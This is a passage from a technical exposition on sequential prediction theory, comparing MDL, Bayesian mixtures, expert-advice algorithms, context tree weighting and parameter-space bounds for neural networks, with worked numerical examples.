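For random sources the gap is just as wide. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, bound the expected sum of squared gaps between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, over all labels and rounds. They assume only that the class contains the true source, whose weight is w. (Without that assumption, as Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, show, both MDL and Bayesian classifiers can stay worse than the best available one forever.)

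| Predictor | Bound on the sum | Value for w = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 6.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,031 |
| Dynamic MDL, not rescaled | 8/w | 8,192 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 21,504 |

All these sums are finite, so each predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. But with two labels and w = 1/1,024, the mixture's probabilities are off by more than 0.1 in at most 347 rounds on average, while the bound for static MDL allows about 1.08 million.

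In the proof for dynamic MDL, the term 1/w comes from rescaling the scores into probabilities. The score of a history is at least w times its true probability, so the telescoping argument for the mixture again gives ln(1/w). However, the scores of the possible next labels can add up to more than the score of the history, because a different hypothesis may be best for each label. Rescaling then lowers the probability of the true label and adds to the log loss. Poland and Hutter show that the total extra loss is at most 1/w on average. With the staggered rivals, each label scores as much as the history, so rescaling adds 1 bit of loss in each of the 1,023 rounds. A mixture avoids this extra loss because its scores for the next labels never add up to more than its score for the history.

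The same paper extends the result to any losses between 0 and 1. If a predictor that knows the source has an expected total loss of L, static MDL's is at most

L + 2√(42L/w) + 42/w.

In the earlier game with two dice, a learner using the mixture could expect a profit after about 4,575 rounds if the dice and the dealer's rule took 20 bits to describe. By this formula, the guarantee for static MDL starts after about 14.5 billion rounds. Static MDL may turn a profit much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

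### Classification and regression

These bounds also apply to the prediction game. Poland and Hutter prove that static MDL's expected sum of squared gaps is at most 21/w for every sequence of inputs, however they are produced. The sum of squared Hellinger distances has the same bound.

The Hellinger version also covers regression with real-valued labels. Suppose each hypothesis is a line with rational coefficients, and the labels scatter around the true line with Gaussian noise of known variance σ². Static MDL selects the line that minimizes the sum of squared errors plus 2σ² ln(1/w), where w is the line's weight. The method's predictions converge to the true line's values. If the true line has weight 1/1,024, the bound implies that predictions are off by more than σ in at most about 91,500 rounds on average.

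### Does the total overstate the harm?

The total error can be exponential even without staggered rivals, which each depart from the true rule at a set time. Poland and Hutter (2006) show this in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, using only coins with fixed biases as hypotheses. The true coin is fair, and the rivals come up heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. There are 2ᴷ − 1 rivals, and every coin takes K bits to describe. Static MDL's expected sum of squared gaps, counting heads only, is then at least (2ᴷ − 5)/84. For K = 20 this is about 12,500, while the mixture's sum is at most 7.

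Ruling out a coin at distance d from the true one takes on the order of 1/d² tosses, and each toss spent following it adds d² to the total. Each rival therefore adds roughly the same amount, however close it is to the fair coin. Each rival takes about four times as long to rule out as the one before, so for K = 20 the full total builds up over a number of tosses that is more than 600,000 digits long.

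After n tosses, the expected squared gap is at most about K/n. If K is 20 bits, the predicted probability of heads after a million tosses is typically off by less than half a percentage point. Poland and Hutter therefore distinguish a "critical" error, which stays large for a long time, from a "tolerable" one, which shrinks steadily but too slowly for the total to stay small. They suggest that the total may be the wrong measure of how fast a predictor converges.

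This is a good reply for coins. Similar per-round guarantees exist for other sources with independent and identically distributed outcomes, especially if the learner penalizes complexity slightly more than usual. The reply doesn't help with the staggered rivals, where dynamic MDL gives the wrong label a probability of 1/2 in each of the 1,023 rounds. An adversary who picks the inputs can create this situation by choosing, in each round, an input on which the currently selected rule is wrong.

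### When MDL keeps up with the mixture

The coin example depends on giving the same code length to coins whose biases are extremely close together, which a natural code doesn't do. If the biases are binary fractions and each one's code has at least as many bits as the fraction has digits, a coin very close to the fair one needs a long code. For such codes, Poland and Hutter prove that static MDL's total squared error is at most a constant times K. The constant in their proof is huge, but in their simulations the total was at most K/2.

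More generally, the total is proportional to K if every coin within 2⁻ᵏ of the true one has a code whose length grows at least in proportion to k. Applying a polynomial or another well-behaved smooth function to the biases preserves the result. If the class has only N coins, the total is at most a constant times N + K. This bound is useful for choosing between a few hypotheses.

Even when the code is the shortest program, Poland and Hutter have only a conjecture that would give a small bound for some coins, and the constant could still be exponential in a feature of the reference machine. They describe a machine that runs ordinary programs after a prefix of N ones, and uses the other strings of N bits for the fair coin and its troublesome rivals. If N is 20, this machine adds only 20 bits to the length of an ordinary program, so it is hard to dismiss as unnatural. The mixture can make up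 for such a choice with about 20 extra bits, but static MDL's total squared error for a fair coin is again at least about 12,500.

All these favorable results concern repeated tosses with no inputs. Poland and Hutter leave open whether they extend to classification, so these results guarantee nothing when an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Drawing a hypothesis at random

A learner can also choose its one hypothesis per round by posterior sampling instead of always taking the heaviest. It draws each hypothesis with probability equal to that hypothesis's current share of the total weight.

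If the hypotheses give definite labels, this is the same as drawing a label from the mixture's probabilities, so the earlier bound of 0.69K expected mistakes applies. With the 1,023 staggered rivals, the learner expects about 6.5 mistakes. If the adversary fixes the inputs beforehand, the learner doesn't need a new draw in every round. It can keep its rule until the rule errs and then draw another from the surviving hypotheses, with the same expected number of mistakes.

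Random sources are harder to analyze because the sampled hypothesis can differ from the true one even when the average over all hypotheses is accurate. Poland (2006), in *The Missing Consistency Theorem for Bayesian Learning*, defines a potential whose expected fall in each round is at least the expected error in that round. Poland and Zeugmann, in *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, give the resulting bound on the total squared error as a constant times

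Π · (ln H + ln(1/w)).

H is the entropy of the prior weights, a measure of how widely they are spread. Π is the largest entropy these weights could reach if the true hypothesis kept its weight, each rival kept any fraction of its own, and the learner rescaled the results to sum to 1. For 1,024 equal weights, H and Π are both about 6.9, and the expression is about 61, compared with 1,024 for 1/w.

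For the class of all programs, the usual weights have infinite entropy, so this bound is infinite. Poland and Zeugmann point out that dividing each program's weight by the square of its length gives a universal sampler with a finite bound. For a 100-bit program, the division has the same effect as adding about 13 bits to its length.

### Mixing only the top few

Another compromise is to average the n hypotheses with the largest current weights. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the expected sum of squared gaps is then at most 6/w + 3 for any n. With n = 1 the method is static MDL, so the theorem also improves on the earlier bound of 21/w for ordinary probability distributions.

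The bound doesn't get smaller as n increases, although voting helps with the staggered rivals. If the learner takes a vote among the top ten rules, a single rival can no longer cause a mistake. But if the rivals err in groups of six and ties are broken unluckily, the next six to err can always be among the top ten and outvote the other four. The 1,023 rivals can then cause 170 mistakes, while the full vote still makes at most 10. A small committee doesn't restore the logarithmic bound because the top ten rules can all be false while the true rule is not yet among them.

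### Committing to one learned model

The bound of K mistakes therefore doesn't apply to a system that trains one model and relies on it, even if the model is the simplest one that fits. For a true source of 100 bits, static MDL guarantees only that the total squared error is at most about 3 × 10³¹, which no real run could exceed. Poland and Zeugmann call this bound "practically irrelevant for all but very small model classes". It also holds only if the learner reconsiders its choice after every label, so it doesn't cover a model that someone selects once and leaves unchanged.

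A single model can still predict well, because the worst case needs many rivals that are about as simple as the truth and fail one after another. Cohen and colleagues compare this with a class in which half the surviving hypotheses are wrong in each round. Starting from a weight of 1/1,024, the true hypothesis would reach a weight of 1 after ten rounds, but when its rivals fail one after another, its weight only doubles in the first 512 rounds. Cohen and colleagues suggest collecting labels for a while before relying on the learner, so that the true hypothesis's weight at the end of this period replaces w in the bound. This works well if the early questions separate the hypotheses, but an adversary can save those questions for later.

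Accurate predictions also don't show that the learner has selected the true model. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the true source always produces 0 and has weight 1/8. A rival, which can have the remaining 7/8, gives the label 1 a probability of 2⁻ᵗ in round t. The rival gives an endless run of zeros a probability of about 0.29, so its score never falls below 0.25, while the true source's score stays at 0.125. Static MDL therefore selects the rival forever, even though its predictions soon become almost perfect. In another of their examples, there is a probability of at least 3/4 that the learner never stops switching between two hypotheses.

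## When no hypothesis is exactly right

A single wrong label can ruin a vote that deletes every rule that errs. Suppose someone mistakenly records 9 as prime in the earlier run with eight rules. The learner then deletes "prime", along with every other rule that gave 9 the label 0. The correct answer for 15 removes all the remaining rules except "a perfect square", and the correct answer for 2 removes that one, leaving the learner with no rules after three questions.

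If the class contains all programs, some rule always fits, because the class includes copies of "prime" with a list of exceptions attached. But each exception makes the rule longer. If "prime" gives the wrong label in a fifth of T rounds, listing those rounds can take about 0.72T bits. A bound of one mistake per bit is then about 0.72T mistakes, which is worse than the T/2 expected from guessing by coin toss.

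### Reducing weights instead of deleting rules

Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm keeps every rule. Whenever a rule errs, the algorithm multiplies that rule's weight by a fixed number β between 0 and 1. It still predicts the label with the larger total weight.

The proof again tracks the total weight W. When the learner errs, at least half of W belongs to rules that also erred, and that part shrinks by the factor β. So W falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. A rule h that errs m times keeps the weight w(h)·βᵐ, which is part of W. After E mistakes by the learner,

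w(h)·βᵐ ≤ W ≤ ((1 + β)/2)ᴱ,

and taking logarithms gives

E ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln(1/w(h))) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

If β is 1/2, the right-hand side is about 2.41 · (m + log₂(1/w(h))). The bound holds for every rule in the class at once, so the labels don't have to follow any of them. The table shows the bound for a rule with weight 1/1,024.

| β | Rule never errs | Rule errs 20 times | Rule errs 1,000 times |
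|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | 10 | no bound | no bound |
| 0.5 | 24 | 72 | 2,433 |
| 0.85 | 88 | 130 | 2,173 |

A gentle penalty loosens the bound if the rule is perfect but tightens it if the rule errs often. As β approaches 1, the factor multiplying m falls towards 2, while the factor multiplying ln(1/w(h)) grows without limit. For N equally weighted rules, Wu and colleagues show that choosing β to suit m gives a bound of 2m plus a term of order √(m ln N).

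### Why the learner has to toss coins

No deterministic learner can bring the factor below 2. Suppose the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Cover's adversary forces T mistakes in T rounds, but one of the two rules errs at most T/2 times.

Ebtekar (2022) asked in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction* whether the universal mixture could match every computable predictor on arbitrary sequences if it always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Tor Lattimore replied with this two-rule example, which shows that it cannot when the loss is the number of mistakes.

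The adversary loses its advantage if it has to fix the label before the learner randomizes its prediction. The exponential weights algorithm gives each rule the weight w(h)·e^(−η·errors), where η is the learning rate. This is the same penalty as before, with β = e^(−η). In each round, the learner draws one rule with probability proportional to its weight, as in posterior sampling, and follows it.

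Let pₜ be the learner's probability of error in round t, which equals the share of the weight on rules that err. The update changes ln W by at most −ηpₜ + η²/8, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. Summing over T rounds and comparing W with the weight that h keeps gives

expected E ≤ m + ln(1/w(h))/η + ηT/8.

The best learning rate is √(8 ln(1/w(h))/T). With it, the learner's regret, meaning its expected number of mistakes beyond the m that h makes, is at most √(T ln(1/w(h))/2). For example, if h has weight 1/1,024 and errs in 200,000 of a million rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 201,862. The weighted majority bound with β = 1/2 is about 482,000.

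In general, the regret has to grow with √T. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, but whichever of "always 0" and "always 1" turns out better makes about 0.4√T fewer on average.

### Learning rates for simple and complex rules

The best learning rate depends on the weight of the rule that turns out to be good, which the learner doesn't know. The table gives the regret bound over a million rounds for a 1-bit rule and a 1,000-bit rule.

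| Learning rate | Regret to the 1-bit rule | Regret to the 1,000-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 (best for 1 bit) | 589 | 294,647 |
| 0.074 (best for 1,000 bits) | 9,318 | 18,616 |

The 1,000-bit rule starts with so little weight that a learner with a low rate takes a very long time to find it. A high rate solves this problem but makes the learner drop a good simple rule after a few chance errors.

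Other methods get close to the best bound for both rules at once. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) credits Hutter and Poland (2005) with the first. That method's regret to each rule h is of order √(T ln(1/w(h))). In *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, Koolen studied which combinations of regrets a learner can achieve, and Lattimore reports that Koolen's answer is exact for two rules.

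A learner can also lower its learning rate over time, so it doesn't need to know T in advance. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, instead put a prior on the learning rate as well as on the rules. For each rule, their algorithm, Squint, tracks the regret R so far and the sum V of the squared per-round regrets. Each pair of a rule and a rate η gets the score e^(ηR − η²V), and Squint sets its probabilities so that the average score under the prior never exceeds 1.

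To see why this limits regret, suppose the prior puts all its weight on a single rate. A rule with weight w then satisfies w·e^(ηR − η²V) ≤ 1, and therefore

R ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηV.

The best rate makes the right-hand side 2√(V ln(1/w)). Since nobody knows this rate in advance, the prior has to cover rates of every size. Koolen and van Erven use a density proportional to 1/η, which gives the rates between 0.001 and 0.002 the same weight as those between 0.1 and 0.2. The total weight is infinite, but the prediction formula contains a factor of η that cancels the 1/η. Not knowing the rate then adds only a term of order ln ln T to ln(1/w), and ln ln T is about 2.6 for a million rounds.

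V is never more than T and can be much smaller. Once one rule is clearly better than the rest and has nearly all the weight, V stops growing, and so does the bound on regret. If several rules do well, their combined weight can replace w, as in the basic bound, but the regret is then an average over those rules.

All these methods use the true label to work out how every rule would have done. Lattimore studies a learner with N possible actions that sees only the reward of the action it chose. If its worst-case regret to one action is B, its regret to some other action must be at least of order TN/B. Constant regret to a favored action means regret proportional to T for all the others. A prior that favors simple rules therefore adds little regret with full feedback, but it can add a great deal when the learner sees only the reward of its chosen action.

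### Why log loss is different

If the learner predicts probabilities and is scored by log loss, the √T term disappears. By dominance, the mixture's regret to any hypothesis h is at most ln(1/w(h)), or log₂(1/w(h)) in bits, however the labels are chosen. For a weight of 1/1,024, the regret is at most 10 bits for any number of rounds.

In the proof for exponential weights, the learner incurs up to η/8 extra loss in each round because it can't predict a label halfway between 0 and 1. By contrast, with log loss and η = 1, the factor e^(−loss) is the probability of the true label. The mixture's probability is exactly the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, so no extra loss builds up.

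This kind of averaging also helps with some other losses. Wu and colleagues give the example of the Brier loss, the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and what happened. They argue that a learner that predicts with the weighted average has a regret of at most 4 ln(1/w(h)), however long the run. For a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,024, this bound is about 28.

### A Bayesian mixture that keeps making mistakes

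A low log loss doesn't guarantee few mistakes. Grünwald and Langford construct a classification problem in which the best rule errs on 20 per cent of inputs, while a Bayesian mixture errs on about 36 per cent however much data it is trained on. This happens even though the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, not chosen by an adversary.

Grünwald and Langford apply Bayes' rule to yes-or-no classifiers by pairing each classifier with an unknown error rate θ. Under each resulting hypothesis, the classifier errs with probability θ, whatever the input. This common conversion makes every hypothesis wrong here.

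The true label is a fair coin toss. Each input contains one bit for every rule, and each rule outputs its own bit. The good rule is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Just under 72.2 per cent of the inputs are "hard", and on those the other rules' bits are independent coin tosses. The other rules are all correct on the easy inputs, so each of them errs on about 36 per cent of all inputs.

The probability that a given bad rule makes no errors on n inputs is about 2^(−0.72n). There are infinitely many bad rules, so some rule among roughly the first 2^(0.72n) will make no errors by luck. The prior weight of rule number k is close to 1/k, so describing this lucky rule takes about 0.72n bits, and encoding the labels with it takes no more. The good rule has a short description, but because it makes errors, encoding the labels with it takes 0.722 bits per label. The proportion of hard inputs is just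 low enough for the lucky rule to have the shorter total code.

The lucky rule does no better than a coin flip on the next hard input. When it errs, another rule with a good record replaces it, and this repeats indefinitely. MDL prediction therefore errs on 36 per cent of inputs. For the full mixture, Grünwald and Langford bias the coins on hard inputs slightly towards the wrong answer, so that combining many bad rules doesn't help.

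The guarantee for log loss still holds. The lucky rules agree on easy inputs and split about evenly on hard ones, so the mixture loses almost nothing on an easy input and about 1 bit on a hard one. Its average loss is just under 0.722 bits per label, slightly better than that of the good rule with its 20 per cent noise, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the good rule.

Grünwald and Langford note that this result holds even if the good rule starts with 99 per cent of the prior weight, or any other share below 100 per cent. The mixture would converge to the hypothesis that combines this rule with 20 per cent noise if that hypothesis gave the true probabilities. The hypothesis doesn't give them here, because on easy inputs the other bits reveal the label.

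The damage has a limit, because each mistake costs at least 1 bit of log loss. If the best rule errs on a fraction μ of inputs, the mixture's long-run error rate is at most the entropy

H(μ) = −μ log₂μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ),

and the construction can reach almost half of this. For a best rule that errs 1 per cent of the time, the mixture can stay at 4 per cent, but not above 8.1 per cent. At 20 per cent the limit is 72 per cent, which is no help, since a coin errs only half the time.

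The failure can't happen with finitely many rules, or with any class of finite VC dimension, such as the thresholds discussed earlier. It also depends on the prior. If the weight of rule k falls like 1/k² instead of 1/k, the highest error rate the construction can force is halved. It then no longer works when the best rule errs 20 per cent of the time, but it can still double an error rate of 1 per cent.

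Grünwald and Langford say that people use Bayesian methods all the time with classes that don't contain the truth, because they rarely know how the noise depends on the input. This is their reply to the objection that the methods were never meant for such classes. But they concede that this conversion is more common for classifiers with real-valued outputs. Decision trees, for example, usually get a separate error rate for each leaf, which avoids the problem but makes the class much larger.

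They also give a method that works, which is to pick the rule with the lowest value of

error rate so far + √((ln(1/w) + ln n)/(2n)).

In the example, the lucky rule scores about 0 + 0.50, and the good rule's score approaches 0.20. Exponential weights also work, because their regret bound holds for every sequence. With a low learning rate, each error reduces a rule's weight only slightly, so making no errors isn't enough to offset a prior weight of 2^(−0.72n).

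### Bayesian prediction and expert advice

Weighted majority and exponential weights are both forms of "prediction with expert advice". Hutter compares a bound for this approach with one for Bayesian prediction, with N equally weighted experts or hypotheses in each case.

| | Total to compare with | Bound on the excess | Excess for N = 1,024 and a total of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | L, the loss of the best expert | 2.8 ln N + 4√(L ln N) | 4,729 |
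| Bayesian mixture | L, the expected mistakes of a predictor that knows the source | 2 ln N + 2√(L ln N) | 2,369 |

The formulas look alike, but the guarantees differ. The bound for expert advice holds on every sequence, and the only randomness is in the learner's own coin tosses. However, it compares the learner only with the experts, which may all be poor. The Bayesian bound compares the learner with the best possible predictor, but it is an average over the source's randomness and requires the true source to be in the class. In Grünwald and Langford's example, the true source is outside the class, so only the bound for expert advice applies.

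A hypothesis close to the true source can be good enough. Hutter shows that if the class contains one, the bound on the mixture's extra log loss rises from ln(1/w) to ln(1/w) + c, where c is the nearby hypothesis's expected extra log loss over the whole run. But c can grow with the length of the run. If a coin comes up heads 51 per cent of the time and the nearest hypothesis gives heads a probability of 50 per cent, c is about 200 after a million tosses.

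In reply to Ebtekar, Hutter advised keeping the Bayesian mixture for log loss but combining the predictors differently for other losses. This advice is sound when we don't know whether the class contains the truth. If it does, the mixture has the smaller bound and doesn't need to randomize.

### Testing the class during a run

A learner can also check whether its probabilities are wrong while it is using them. Ng and Ciletti (2026), in *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, do this with imaginary bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if the learner's probabilities were correct. If they are correct, the capital is a martingale with expected value 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore gives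 at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the entire run, even if one checks after every round.

The simplest gambler uses a rival predictor. If the rival assigns probability q to the outcome that occurs and the learner assigns it p, the gambler's capital is multiplied by q/p. The base-2 logarithm of the capital is therefore the difference in total log loss, in bits, and an alarm at 20 means that the rival is ahead by 4.3 bits. If the learner is a mixture and the rival is a hypothesis in its class with weight w, the capital can never exceed 1/w. A gambler whose capital exceeds 1/w must therefore be exploiting a pattern that this hypothesis doesn't capture.

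Other gamblers bet on a number u between 0 and 1. The test computes u by adding the probabilities of all outcomes the learner considered less likely than the actual one, plus a random fraction of the actual outcome's own probability. If the learner gives 1 a probability of 0.9, u falls at random between 0.1 and 1 when a 1 appears, and between 0 and 0.1 when a 0 appears. When the learner's probabilities are right, the values of u are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1.

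Ng and Ciletti apply two such gamblers to context tree weighting, a computable Bayesian mixture that predicts each bit from at most D preceding bits. The "power" gambler bets that values of u will be too high or too low overall. The "autocorrelation" gambler bets that values a fixed number of rounds apart will move together. If the source is stable but its pattern is longer than D bits, the learner's probabilities eventually become right on average, so the power gambler stops winning, but the autocorrelation gambler can still win. So a late win by the power gambler suggests that the source has changed, and a win by the autocorrelation gambler suggests that D is too small.

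In one experiment that combined both faults, the source repeated a 12-bit pattern and switched to the reversed pattern at step 200, while the learner could look back only 3 bits. Over 20 runs, the autocorrelation gambler won heavily but didn't reliably detect the switch, while the power gambler did detect it.

The gambler has to bet on the right kind of error to detect it. On the same 12-bit pattern without a switch, autocorrelation bets at distances of 4 to 11 steps found nothing, but adding a distance of 12 exposed the problem. Trying every combination of distances soon becomes impractical, so Ng and Ciletti also trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to place the bets. They tested it on a sequence in which each bit was the exclusive-or of the bits 4, 13 and 17 places earlier, so it was 1 when an odd number of them were 1. The transformer found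 the pattern in most of 20 runs, but only after more than 1,000 steps.

These small experiments on artificial binary sequences show that the test can miss faults. Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any gambler, but there is no similar limit on missed faults. During those first 1,000 steps, the next bit was completely predictable, but the learner had not learned the pattern and the test had not yet raised an alarm.

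The limit on false alarms also requires the learner's probabilities to be correct from the first round, which they aren't while it is still learning. Ng and Ciletti therefore recommend a waiting period before acting on alarms. Their algorithm then restarts the learner if the source seems to have changed, and increases D if the pattern seems too long. Without the waiting period, the algorithm would keep changing the learner before the learner had seen enough data. After a restart, the mixture begins again from its prior weights, so it can again lose up to log₂(1/w) bits more than the best hypothesis.

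## Mixtures that can be computed, and neural networks

No program can compute the universal mixture, and a vote over an explicit list has to check every rule in every round. But a program can compute some very large mixtures exactly, because their hypotheses share most of their parts. The standard example is context tree weighting, the predictor in the tests above. Frans Willems and colleagues published it in 1995 as a data compression method.

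### Context tree weighting

Each hypothesis is a tree that reads at most the last D bits of a sequence and gives a probability for the next one. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three leaves. If the last bit was 1, the tree reads no further. If it was 0, the tree also reads the bit before it, and has one probability for histories that end in 10 and another for 00. After the history 1110, which ends in 10, the tree gives the next bit a 30 per cent chance of being 1.

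The learner is given neither the right tree nor the right probabilities. It estimates the probabilities with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context, the estimator gives 1 a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). This formula comes from mixing all biases of a coin. On any n bits, its log loss exceeds that of the best bias by at most ½ log₂n + 1 bits.

The trees get their weights from a self-delimiting code. Starting at the top, one writes 1 for each branching point and 0 for each leaf, except that a leaf at depth D needs no symbol because the tree can't branch further there. If D is 2, the three-leaf tree has the code 101 and the weight 1/8, and there are four other trees. The table shows all five after a learner that started from two zeros has seen the nine bits 100100100.

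| Contexts | Code | Starting weight | Probability of the nine bits | Weight afterwards | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/2 | 0.0008 | 5% | 35% |
| 1, 0 | 100 | 1/8 | 0.0015 | 2% | 50% |
| 1, 10, 00 | 101 | 1/8 | 0.0305 | 45% | 87.5% |
| 01, 11, 0 | 110 | 1/8 | 0.0015 | 2% | 50% |
| 01, 11, 10, 00 | 111 | 1/8 | 0.0305 | 45% | 87.5% |

The mixture gives an 83 per cent chance that the next bit is 1, the bit that continues the pattern. Its total log loss so far is 6.9 bits, compared with 5.0 for the three-leaf tree. The difference of 1.9 bits is less than the tree's code length of 3 bits. The four-leaf tree does as well as the three-leaf tree because the context 11 never occurs.

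With larger D, listing the trees is hopeless. There are 677 for D = 4 and 458,330 for D = 5, and for D = 20 the number of trees has about 185,000 digits. The algorithm instead keeps counts for each context c and computes

P(c) = ½ · KT(c) + ½ · P(0c) · P(1c),

where KT(c) is the estimator's probability for the bits that followed c, and 0c and 1c are the contexts one bit longer. The KT term covers the trees that have a leaf at c, and the product covers all the trees that branch there. At depth D, P(c) is simply KT(c). In the example, P(1) is 0.3125 and P(0) is 0.0513, so the value at the top is ½ · 0.0008 + ½ · 0.3125 · 0.0513, or 0.0084. Adding up the five trees gives the same number. A new bit changes the counts only for the D + 1 contexts that match the end of the history, so an update with D = 20 touches 21 nodes.

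On any sequence of n bits, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a tree with m leaves, whatever its probabilities, by less than

(code length of the tree) + m · (½ log₂(n/m) + 1),

as long as n is at least m. The three-leaf tree can predict 100100100… perfectly, so over a million bits the mixture loses less than 33.5 bits and makes at most 33 mistakes. Raising D from 2 to 20 lengthens the tree's code to 10100 and adds only 2 bits to the bound. The logarithm of n appears because a leaf's probability can be any real number, and a longer run requires the learner to find it more precisely. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) extends the algorithm to alphabets of any size.

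Veness and colleagues also allow the best model to change during a run. A learner can weight whole sequences of models, giving more weight to those that rarely switch. On n bits of data, its log loss is at most (s + 1)(log₂N + log₂n) bits more than that of any sequence that switches s times among N models. For two models and three switches in a million bits, this bound is about 84 bits. Applying this weighting at every node of the context tree takes the same order of time as before, and it consistently improved compression on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files.

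Both methods are weak on rules that have short programs but need large trees. The exclusive-or rule from the earlier tests, which combines the bits 4, 13 and 17 places back, is easy to program. But a tree has to read all 17 bits on every path before it can predict anything, so it needs 2¹⁷ = 131,072 leaves.

### Programs with limited length, time and memory

A more general mixture uses all programs that stay within fixed limits. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) considers every program of a given length, say 1,000 bits, that reads an input and gives probabilities for its label. The machine halts any program that exceeds a limit on time or memory.

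Every 1000-bit program has the same weight, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but simple rules still get more weight than complex ones. If a rule takes only 100 bits to write, the other 900 bits can be anything, so about 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute it, and their total weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The usual dominance argument then shows that the mixture's expected total log loss is at most

(length of p in bits) + (expected total log loss of p)

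for any program p within the limits and any inputs. No program in the class has to be exactly right. If an 80-bit program loses 0.1 bits per label over 10,000 labels, the mixture loses at most 1,080 bits. Changing the reference machine adds the length of an interpreter, as before, but the new machine also needs somewhat more time and memory. A program that ran for t steps may now need a constant times t log t.

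This mixture is computable, so some program outputs the opposite of every prediction it makes. That program must exceed the limits, because otherwise the bound would cap the number of mistakes. The mixture still takes too much computation to use, because programs, unlike context trees, have no known structure that would let the learner add up their predictions all at once. Even if programs were limited to 100 bits, the learner would have to run about 10³⁰ of them for every label.

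### From program length to parameter volume

Bushnaq's main result uses the parameter settings of a neural network as hypotheses, instead of programs. The learner starts with equal belief in every setting within a large box. It predicts with the average of every setting's prediction, weighted by its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule after each label.

No single setting has positive weight, for the same reason that most real-valued thresholds have none. But many settings give nearly the same predictions. Take any reference network, and let V be the share of the box in which the network's log probabilities, in bits, are within ε of the reference network's for every possible input and label. The learner's expected total log loss over N predictions is then at most

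log₂(1/V) + Nε + (expected total log loss of the reference network).

To prove this, we ignore all settings outside this matching region, which can only lower the average. Each setting inside the region gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that the reference network gives it. Over N labels, the mixture therefore gives the sequence at least V · 2^(−Nε) times the reference network's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound. Here log₂(1/V) is the number of bits needed to locate the network in parameter space to the required precision, and it plays the role of program length.

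If V is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for ε = 0.001, the extra loss over a million predictions is at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits. A smaller ε lowers Nε but also shrinks V. In singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models with redundant parameters, the corresponding volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Bushnaq leaves open whether V behaves the same way. If it does, the best ε is about 1.44λ/N, and the extra loss grows only with the logarithm of N.

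The learning coefficient is also linked to description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that neural networks have a two-part code whose extra length, for large amounts of data, depends on this coefficient. In its experiments, networks with higher estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress.

### Why the networks must agree on every input

In singular learning theory, a network is close to the truth if its average error is small over the distribution that produced the training data. As with PAC guarantees, a small average error isn't enough if an adversary can keep choosing the rare inputs on which two networks differ. Bushnaq's bound holds for any inputs because it requires the networks to agree on every input.

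The requirement can be weaker if some inputs will never occur. For example, if no image will exceed a certain brightness, the networks need not agree on brighter ones, which can increase V and so lower the bound.

The definitions suggest that log₂(1/V) is larger than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, although Bushnaq guesses that it tends to be smaller. If the reference network gives the true probabilities, any network that matches it within ε on every input also matches it within ε on average. The region of networks that match on every input is therefore smaller than the region that match on average, so it takes more bits to describe. It is not known how many extra bits this protection against an adversary requires.

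### Do networks favor short programs?

The bound is useful only if good predictors take up a reasonable share of parameter space. Bushnaq states two conjectures that would make learning over parameters almost equivalent to learning over programs.

A mixture over limited programs may predict about as well as any network, with a larger error bound because the program must also describe the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any desired precision.

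The other conjecture is the converse, that Bayesian learning over a network's parameters predicts about as well as any limited program, after allowing for the need to describe the programs' machine to the network. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. The definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and there is no reason to expect that giving all polynomials equal prior probability would favor short programs. The conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since both can simulate a limited universal machine. But Bushnaq's attempts at a proof for transformers kept giving a bound with a multiple of the program's length instead of the length itself. The difficulty is stopping unused parameters from interfering with the computation, whatever their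 values.

Without this converse, a rule with a 100-bit program might occupy far less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of parameter space, and the mistake bound for the network could be very large.

Partial evidence supports it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions a narrow network can compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the preference extends to all short programs. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which neural networks with random parameters tended to compute simple Boolean functions, a pattern they compare to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much, because it leaves open which kinds of data such a preference is appropriate for.

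### Networks that imitate a mixture

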